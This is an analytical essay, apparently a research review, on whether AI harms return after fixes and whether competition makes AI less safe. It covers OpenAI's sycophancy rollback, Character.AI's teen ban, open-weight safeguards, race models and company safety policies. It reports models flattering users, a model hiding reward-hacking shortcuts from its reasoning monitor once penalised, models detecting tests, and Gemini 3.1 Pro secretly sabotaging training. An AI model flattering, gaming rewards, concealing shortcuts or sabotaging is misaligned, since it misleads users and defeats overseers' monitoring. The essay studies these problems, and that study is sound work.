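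OpenAI's training rewards answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Several changes had each looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer gets 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer gets 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5, so training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody asked for flattery.

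So far this is a technical failure, and a monopolist using the same signals could have made the same mistake. The decision to release the update is harder to classify. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It launched the update anyway because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". Pleasing users is a commercial aim. The company's account doesn't mention competitors, but a company has little reason to volunteer that competition influenced its decision.

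OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, since people may come to regret advice they enjoyed. But it still measures what users like, so it could reward flattery they never regret.

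### What happened to flattery afterwards

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. They sent each model 60 opening messages from a user leaning one way on a decision, such as how to invest money, and counted the arguments for and against that leaning. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

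The economists also looked for market pressure toward sycophancy. In an experiment with 1,500 people, some used an ordinary chatbot and others used one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant. A company would therefore probably not win customers by making its chatbot more flattering.

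This doesn't fully rule out market pressure as a cause. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If that is right, a company that removed the remaining flattery might lose customers, and competition would be keeping flattery at its current level. They didn't offer anyone a less flattering chatbot, so this is conjecture. Their participants also had short conversations about economic decisions and rated them immediately, which reveals little about why a lonely or distressed person keeps coming back for months.

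Flattering text may also do less harm than people assume. When participants leaning in opposite directions consulted the ordinary chatbot, their decisions moved closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive them further apart. Even the more sycophantic version did not drive them apart, although it removed most of the convergence. Most likely, the chatbots supplied useful information along with the flattery, and users partly discounted the flattery.

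Results for a single family of models were less steady. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts meant to invite flattery or agreement, scoring the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. The smaller Flash model went from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.71 in 2.5, then back to 1.53 in 3.0. The larger Pro model scored 1.94 in generation 2.5, worse than Flash, but improved to 1.46 in 3.0. Google's models became much more capable over this period but ended up about as sycophantic as they started.

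The study has obvious weaknesses. The judge was one of the Gemini models being tested, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included Keough and three family members. Scores from another company's model, DeepSeek, mostly matched the judge's, and the rise in generation 2.5 was probably too large to be an artefact. Keough speculates that better reasoning helped the larger model find grounds for agreeing with people, which would be a technical cause. Nothing in the data points to competition as a cause, but the study wasn't designed to look for it.

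Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, while an elaborate procedure for checking claims cut it only to 1.42. Perhaps companies haven't used such a simple remedy to eliminate flattery because users would dislike the result. The instruction may also make a model needlessly argumentative in ordinary conversation, which prompts designed to invite flattery would not reveal.

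Companies may also bring flattery back while trying to make a chatbot pleasant. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 study in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A friendly manner helps sell a chatbot, so market pressure could bring flattery back this way even if no company wanted it.

Of the faults considered here, the extreme flattery of April 2025 comes closest to having been fixed for good. Conlon and Schwardmann's deliberately sycophantic chatbot was more sycophantic than all 102 models on the market, and the series shows no drift towards its level through September 2026. The series can't include the update that OpenAI withdrew, so we don't know how far flattery fell, and every model still flatters to some degree. But extreme flattery hasn't returned in more than a year of new models. The fault was obvious within days and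 easy to undo, and, as with household gas, no competitor stood to gain much by bringing the danger back.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI is a service on which people talk to artificial characters that other users have created. Its website had about 184 million visits a month (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Families sued Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers who had become attached to chatbots suffered mental health crises or died by suicide. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, and limit them to two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

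The ban changed who could use the chatbots but left the models largely unchanged, so it could fail if minors lied about their age or switched to another service. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age limits as weakly enforced and says that users could easily give a false age. The company promised better age checks along with the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the checks would work and whether one company's limit would solve the wider problem.

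Minors had other chatbots they could use. In March 2026, four months after the ban, the children's media organisation Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, and 67% had tried an AI chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried AI Chatbots* (2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Yet nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most young people say they use them for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

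These figures show that children could still easily use chatbots after the ban, but not that the harm moved. A child who asked a chatbot about fractions once counts as having tried one, and any change can't be measured without a comparable survey from before the ban.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected Reddit posts about teenagers relying too heavily on companion chatbots. Of these, 2,254 came from the main Character.AI forum, 545 from ChatGPT's, 329 from Janitor AI's and 192 from Replika's. These totals partly reflect the size of each forum and don't show who switched after November 2025, but they suggest that several services could cause the same problem. Switching seems to have been fairly easy, since *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), another study of Reddit, has a category for posts about moving from Character.AI to its competitors, including tools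 users built to help each other move.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy* (Ruwitch, 2026) also mentions the loss of talented staff. CBS News reported that the company would keep operating while it sought a buyer, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property.

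Concluding that Character.AI went bankrupt because caution put it at a competitive disadvantage would require evidence that the ban reduced its revenue and that less careful competitors gained that revenue. The lawsuits came before the ban, and legal trouble alone might have bankrupted the company. If many teenagers did move to other AI companions, the return of the harm would be market-driven, because the companies that received them gained users. Nobody appears to have tracked whether they did.

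The case also makes the line between technical and upstream work less clear, because the threat of liability, an upstream force, helped bring about the restriction. But families sued only some companies, and the ban covered only one service. A rule for all companion chatbots would be more like removing the poison from every home's gas supply, at least if companies could check ages reliably.

### A penalty on written reasoning

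Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. An obvious fix is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%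 to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown and become harder to see.

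For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since this kind of training often increases shortcuts anyway.

The harm returned here for almost entirely technical reasons. The penalty applied to what the model wrote, but the rewards still favoured shortcuts, so training produced behaviour that satisfied both. A developer with no competitors would have got the same result. The remedy is also technical and takes little effort. Developers can leave the reasoning unpenalised and try to detect shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

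Competition could still make matters worse, because good tests of the solutions take time to build and a rushed developer may settle for reasoning that looks clean. This is a guess about other developers, and the experiment provides no evidence for it.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Anybody can download an open-weight model. This difference matters a great deal for preventing misuse. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts, and a trusted access programme, which usually means giving vetted users abilities that the public can't have. All of these depend on the developer's control over access. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot monitor how people use it or cut off their access,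 and users can retrain it to weaken the refusals it learned.

The best open-weight models have recently been some months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's safeguards therefore fully protect against misuse of a dangerous ability only until an open model has the same ability. The earlier break-even model for the safety portfolio can describe this if *d* is the delay before the open model arrives and *ρ* is the share of prevented misuse that then returns.

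Suppose the delay is six months, 90% of the misuse returns afterwards, and the ability stays dangerous for three years, until people have built defences against it. The safeguards then prevent as much misuse as complete protection would in 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75 years, or a quarter of the total. If the defences are ready after one year, the same safeguards prevent 0.55 years' worth, which is more than half. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily a safeguard's value depends on how quickly other people build defences.

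Each new generation of closed models also renews the protection. When an open model catches up with last year's closed models, this year's have new abilities, which their safeguards cover. So the public can freely misuse the abilities that leading models had some months ago, but not their newest ones. This protection matters more when models improve quickly, because a six-month gap then means a larger difference in ability.

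It is very hard to establish how much misuse has moved to open models. The developer of a closed model can count the requests it refuses and the accounts it closes, but it can't see where the users behind them go next. Some give up, and others may lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves. A fall in misuse on one company's service is therefore weak evidence of a fall overall.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the upstream view. A sole developer would not have to worry that someone else would offer the same ability without safeguards. Companies that publish their weights often do so to win users from the leaders, so market competition is part of the reason the harm returns. Another part is that universities and governments also release models, and methods spread through papers and people changing jobs. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release, or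 making its safeguards harder to strip out, could help with open models too. But every developer of a capable open model would have to adopt these measures, and a developer may refuse if they make the model less useful.

### Rising capability and missing comparisons

Only Google's training run had a comparison that isolates the effect of the change. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Character.AI applied its ban to the whole service. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned chatbots to people, but they measured the effects of flattery, not of OpenAI's fix. Without better comparisons, it is hard to distinguish a harm that returned from one that would have grown anyway.

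Models also became more capable over the same period, which can distort the results in either direction. A more capable model may give sounder advice even while it flatters, and it may also be better at detecting tests. The number of people using AI also grew greatly, with ChatGPT reaching a billion weekly users by 2026. If a fix halves the rate of harmful answers while use triples, the total number of harmful answers rises by half, even though the fix worked and no harm returned by another route.

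Even when the same fault recurs, the recurrence doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic, for example, describes tests in which several kinds of misconduct recur across different models. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training process. The pattern could result from developers' similar training methods or from the similar commercial pressure they face.

The selection of cases probably makes harms seem to return more often than they do. OpenAI's flattery problem and Character.AI's troubles made the news because something went badly wrong, whereas a fault that engineers fixed permanently would leave little public trace. Developers could correct for this by rerunning their old tests on every new model and publishing all the results. For harms that may move between companies, researchers would also have to follow the users. For instance, they could have recruited teenagers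 before the teenagers lost access to Character.AI in November 2025, then recorded what they used next and how they were doing a year later.

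## Whether competition makes AI less safe

Much of the case for upstream work assumes that competition makes AI developers less careful. Critch's picture of competition as a control loop, for instance, works only if careful firms lose ground. Whether competition has this effect seems to depend on the kind of harm. In economists' models, competition tends to increase dangers that everyone shares, but it can lead firms to spend more on preventing faults that drive customers away. Studies of other industries fit this pattern fairly well, but there is little direct evidence from AI companies.

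### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) sets out a model that many later ones build on. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution reduces a team's chance of coming first. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

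A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose five teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and μ is 2. A team considers cutting its safety level, s, by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005, and winning instead of losing is worth s, so it gains 0.005s. But if it wins, which happens one time in five, the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain exceeds this loss whenever s is above 0.4, so all five teams end up at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, each wins half the time, so the same cut lowers a team's expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is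 never larger than that, so both teams keep every precaution.

Knowledge makes matters worse. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. The second team can overtake it only by being at least 0.3 less safe, and since losing is worth nothing, the second team would go all the way down to zero. The leader therefore can't raise its own safety above 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster if that is its lead. The formulas give these overall chances of disaster when μ is 2:

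| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

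Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study sharing the winner's prize and includes a formula for each team's expected payoff. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and full information expect about 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 each if both took every precaution.

These percentages follow from invented inputs, and the model's most important assumption is that safety slows a team down. If a precaution didn't slow teams down, nobody would skip it. In the model, each team also chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the others do.

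### A catastrophe that everyone shares

One might expect a large enough danger to stop a race, since no company wants to destroy itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in 2025, argued that it would not. Two rivals decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. Whoever goes first pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. If the system is unsafe, both rivals lose D. When the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

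Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

For example, suppose the cost is 10, the chance of a safe system is 80% and the loss from catastrophe is 200. Each rival would rather lead than follow once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". At a value of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and deploys anyway, because a follower expects to lose 40. If the loss from catastrophe doubles to 400, the top of the region rises to 112.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a greater danger widens the range of values at which the rivals deploy at an expected loss.

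Rivals feel more pressure to deploy first when each believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. By its own estimate, each would prevent an expected loss of 20 (a tenth of 200) by going first, which is more than the cost of deploying. Each would therefore deploy even if its system had no commercial value.

Tan's result depends heavily on what happens if a rival waits. The follower loses 40 only because the other side deploys at once in its place. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 18. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation could be stable when the harm from a misaligned system outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they studied the choice before a race begins, whereas here the race is already under way and each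 side assumes the other will accelerate. That may describe some races, but it assumes the answer to much of what one would want to know.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other over time. Developing the technology further risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows its rival is rational, they don't race forever. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to notice and stop too, so both firms may keep racing until disaster.

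Their follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can choose any speed from a pause to a full race. Racing can be an equilibrium when the danger is low, but not when it is high enough. In one version, when the danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology, so technical progress alone may not calm a race.

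These models also have conflicting implications for transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find information dangerous because a team can use it to work out how much safety it must give up to win, while Fudenberg and Koh find that information makes mutual restraint possible. The results differ mainly because of what rivals learn and whether they can act on it later. A developer may hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but it may be able to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. Tan expects both effects. Reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, but a laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. The models with repeated choices are more realistic, because AI companies release products repeatedly and watch each other closely. However, the companies can't see inside each other's training runs, so they lack the transparency that those models'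 hopeful results depend on.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Competition could raise risk by leaving less time for safety research, even if no laboratory cuts its safety budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a period in which AI automates AI research. Each laboratory puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and decides how much of the rest to use for making its systems more capable. When the laboratories race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

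The laboratories race because they compete for the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

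The large share attributed to competition is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gan took the racing speed from a published scenario and then calculated how much the laboratories must value the prize to choose it. At that speed, slowing down enough to add a month would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger explain forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, so Gan attributes the rest to competition. With this method, Gan would attribute real laboratories' speed to competition even if they moved fast for another reason, such as excitement or a belief that the danger is small. The method also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no level of interest in the prize then produces the assumed speed.

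As a rough comparison, making every laboratory in the model devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The common rule on speed lowers it to 4% without devoting any more computing power to safety. A single laboratory that adopts the slower pace on its own achieves much less, because its rivals slow down less than they would under the rule.

### Ordinary faults in a competitive market

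Competition looks much better when the harm is a product that annoys its buyers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, its agency loses money and reputation. The agency and the provider can each make such errors rarer by paying for more safety training.

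An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers move between them, so each spends more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose that five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable errors, and that the provider does little training of its own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm uses about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

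More competitors do not necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces each firm's safety data by about a fifth, because each firm sells less and has less to gain from avoiding errors. The amount that would maximise joint profit falls by almost half, so each firm's safety data is higher relative to that amount even though it has fallen.

The provider may well underinvest in safety training, because the training helps every firm but the provider receives only the share of the benefit that it can negotiate in fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and wins half of the benefit, and that returns on its data diminish fairly quickly (Tsoy's measure of how well the data transfers to the firms' own tasks is 0.5). As long as the firms also do some training, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit.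 This is the more worrying result for AI safety, because the companies that build the most capable models are providers. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider wouldn't help in this model, since the provider would pass the cost back through higher fees.

This applies only to everyday errors. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes a language model less useful, so the result is not evidence that competition would protect anyone from a disaster.

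### Which assumptions reverse the result

Who pays for an accident matters most. Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $10 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $2 billion. If the company would have to pay for the whole accident, skipping the test costs it $20 million on average, so it runs the test. If outsiders bear 90% of the damage, skipping costs the company only $2 million on average, so it skips the test. Competition can lead even a company that would pay for the whole accident to skip the test. If launching earlier would also take $20 million of business from rivals, the company gains $30 million by skipping, which exceeds the $20 million average cost, although society gains nothing from the business that changes hands.

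The travel agencies in Tsoy's model bear the losses from their chatbots' errors. A developer that caused a catastrophe would also suffer, but it could lose only what it has, and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought its product.

Buyers also have to recognise safety and care about it, which is unlikely when the danger is a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Even specialists have trouble measuring such dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer that spent heavily to reduce such a danger would struggle to prove to customers that it had succeeded.

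In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, while a narrow lead is dangerous. That suggests that breaking up or slowing the leading company could make a race worse, whatever its effect on prices. Yet Gan finds that laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if all of them publish every advance immediately, which leaves nobody with any lead. The two results are compatible because close rivals race when a little extra effort can put one of them ahead, and in Gan's case no amount of effort can do that. Real open releases come late and leave things out, so they probably wouldn't have this effect.

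Together, the models imply that competition is most dangerous where outsiders bear the harm, customers can't see the risk, and a small saving of time can decide who wins. Catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems fits that description well. The risk of a coding assistant deleting files does not, so competition may do more good than harm in that case.

### Evidence from other fields

One expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recalled similar behaviour in the car and chemical industries and expected the pressure to be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything. Researchers have measured how competition affects quality in several fields, though none resembles AI very closely.

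Some of the cleanest evidence comes from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The public database where they deposit their results, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how promising each project looked before it began. The more promising projects attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them sooner and produced lower-quality structures.

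Important proteins might also have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between importance and lower quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that the race to publish caused much of the decline. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures added since the database was founded in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

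The reward for finishing first in these races is surprisingly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. So competition can reduce quality even when the losers are rewarded too. It can also do so when anyone can look up the quality, if the rewards depend more on speed. However, a poor protein structure harms nobody directly, and another team can redo it.

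Vehicle emissions testing is closer to AI safety in one respect, because most of the people who benefit from strict tests, through cleaner air, are not the ones paying for them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and competition made garages more responsive to them. The garages were not randomly assigned competitors, so some of the difference could reflect the neighbourhoods they served. The same problem might arise if an AI company hired its own safety auditors from a competitive market.

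The results from banking are mixed. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) compared 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. Banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely where regulations and institutions restricted competition. Having few companies evidently doesn't mean having little competition. This matters for AI, where a handful of companies build the leading models and compete fiercely.

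An airline's profits may affect its safety more than the number of its rivals does. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents afterwards, and the link was stronger among the smaller ones. Competition could therefore reduce safety by reducing profits. But flying as a whole kept getting safer after deregulation in 1978, so any such effect was smaller than the gains from better technology and regulation.

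On balance, I think these studies support the claim that competition lowers quality when customers don't reward it. They provide little evidence about how large the effect would be in AI, and even less about rare disasters, which none of them measured.

### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

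Each unsafe choice added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in three of five rounds would face a 36% risk. As in an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk fell only on the player who took it.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings in the title come from later exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

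The best-supported of those findings is that players responded to each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead made a player less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113).

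The experiment can't show that competition made people less safe, because everyone competed under the same rules. A control group playing alone would have helped, particularly since unsafe development paid more even without a rival. The experiment does offer some evidence that carelessness spreads. If that also holds for companies, one developer's shortcut could do damage beyond what its own systems cause, by making other developers less careful.

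### What AI companies have written into their policies

Leading AI companies publish policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities, and some of these policies mention rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had contained a similar provision since October 2024. The company reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic's system would add little to it.

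That reasoning resembles the follower's position in Tan's model, where the catastrophe threatens everyone whatever the follower does. It is sound if the second system adds no danger. But if two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total from 10% to 19%. Each company may also believe that the other moved first.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is probably the clearest case of competition affecting a leading developer's safety policy, because the company itself gave competition as a reason.

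Even so, Anthropic's explanation does not prove that competition caused the change. It is easier for a company to blame rivals than to admit that a promise had become a burden, and Amodei also defended the change on grounds of flexibility. The revision also committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models, which outsiders such as METR have since been able to criticise. Nobody has shown how much the revision as a whole changed the danger from Anthropic's systems.

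Former employees provide some further evidence. Tan cites safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. That May, the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, after both of its leaders resigned. People who resign in protest aren't representative of all staff, but they know things about the company that outsiders don't.

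Some AI companies have added safeguards despite intense commercial competition. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to the same report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. But most such measures are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have made some of them law, so in most places a company under pressure can rewrite its own rules.

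Joint promises have so far not limited the speed of AI development. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and no speed limit. The audits might reduce risk by improving safety work, but in Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

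### Rivalry without a market

Some critics of the focus on market competition point out that governments race too. The Soviet Union had no competing private companies, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons quickly, often with poor precautions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. If state programmes behave like this, changing the structure of the AI market might achieve little.

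The race models support this objection. The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't mention customers or shareholders, and its teams could just as easily be ministries. Fudenberg and Koh treat their players as profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The earlier table also suggests that a merger could barely help. Five firms with an enmity of 0.5 and full information have a 45% chance of disaster. If governments merged them into two national programmes with an enmity of 1, the chance would fall only to 42%.

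History only partly supports the objection. The Sverdlovsk plant belonged to a weapons programme with a foreign rival, so it fits the view that rivalry causes carelessness. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which critics also mention, fits less well, since no competitor was about to overtake the Soviet Union in running that reactor. Secrecy and unaccountable officials explain Chernobyl better, and they would be dangerous with or without a race.

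Rivalry between states can also leave competition between companies unchecked, because a government that fears a foreign rival is less likely to restrain its own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" as an example of how the wish to beat China can weaken rules for American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same pressure and adds that mistrust between countries makes it harder to verify any safeguards they agree on.

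Market structure still matters, because it affects who pays for accidents and how many developers can cause one. But a reform that only reduced competition among American companies would leave the foreign rivalry in place, along with the argument that the country would fall behind if it put safety first. The strength of that argument depends partly on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States could take more precautions on its own than talk of a race suggests, and racing might provoke China to race too.

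## Whether upstream conditions can be changed in time

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the usual example of governments and companies dealing with a shared danger before it became a disaster. Even so, rich countries took 22 years after the first scientific warning to end nearly all production of the responsible chemicals. AI developers replace their models within months, so reforms that slow may come too late. Some upstream measures can work much faster, but most current AI laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

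### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

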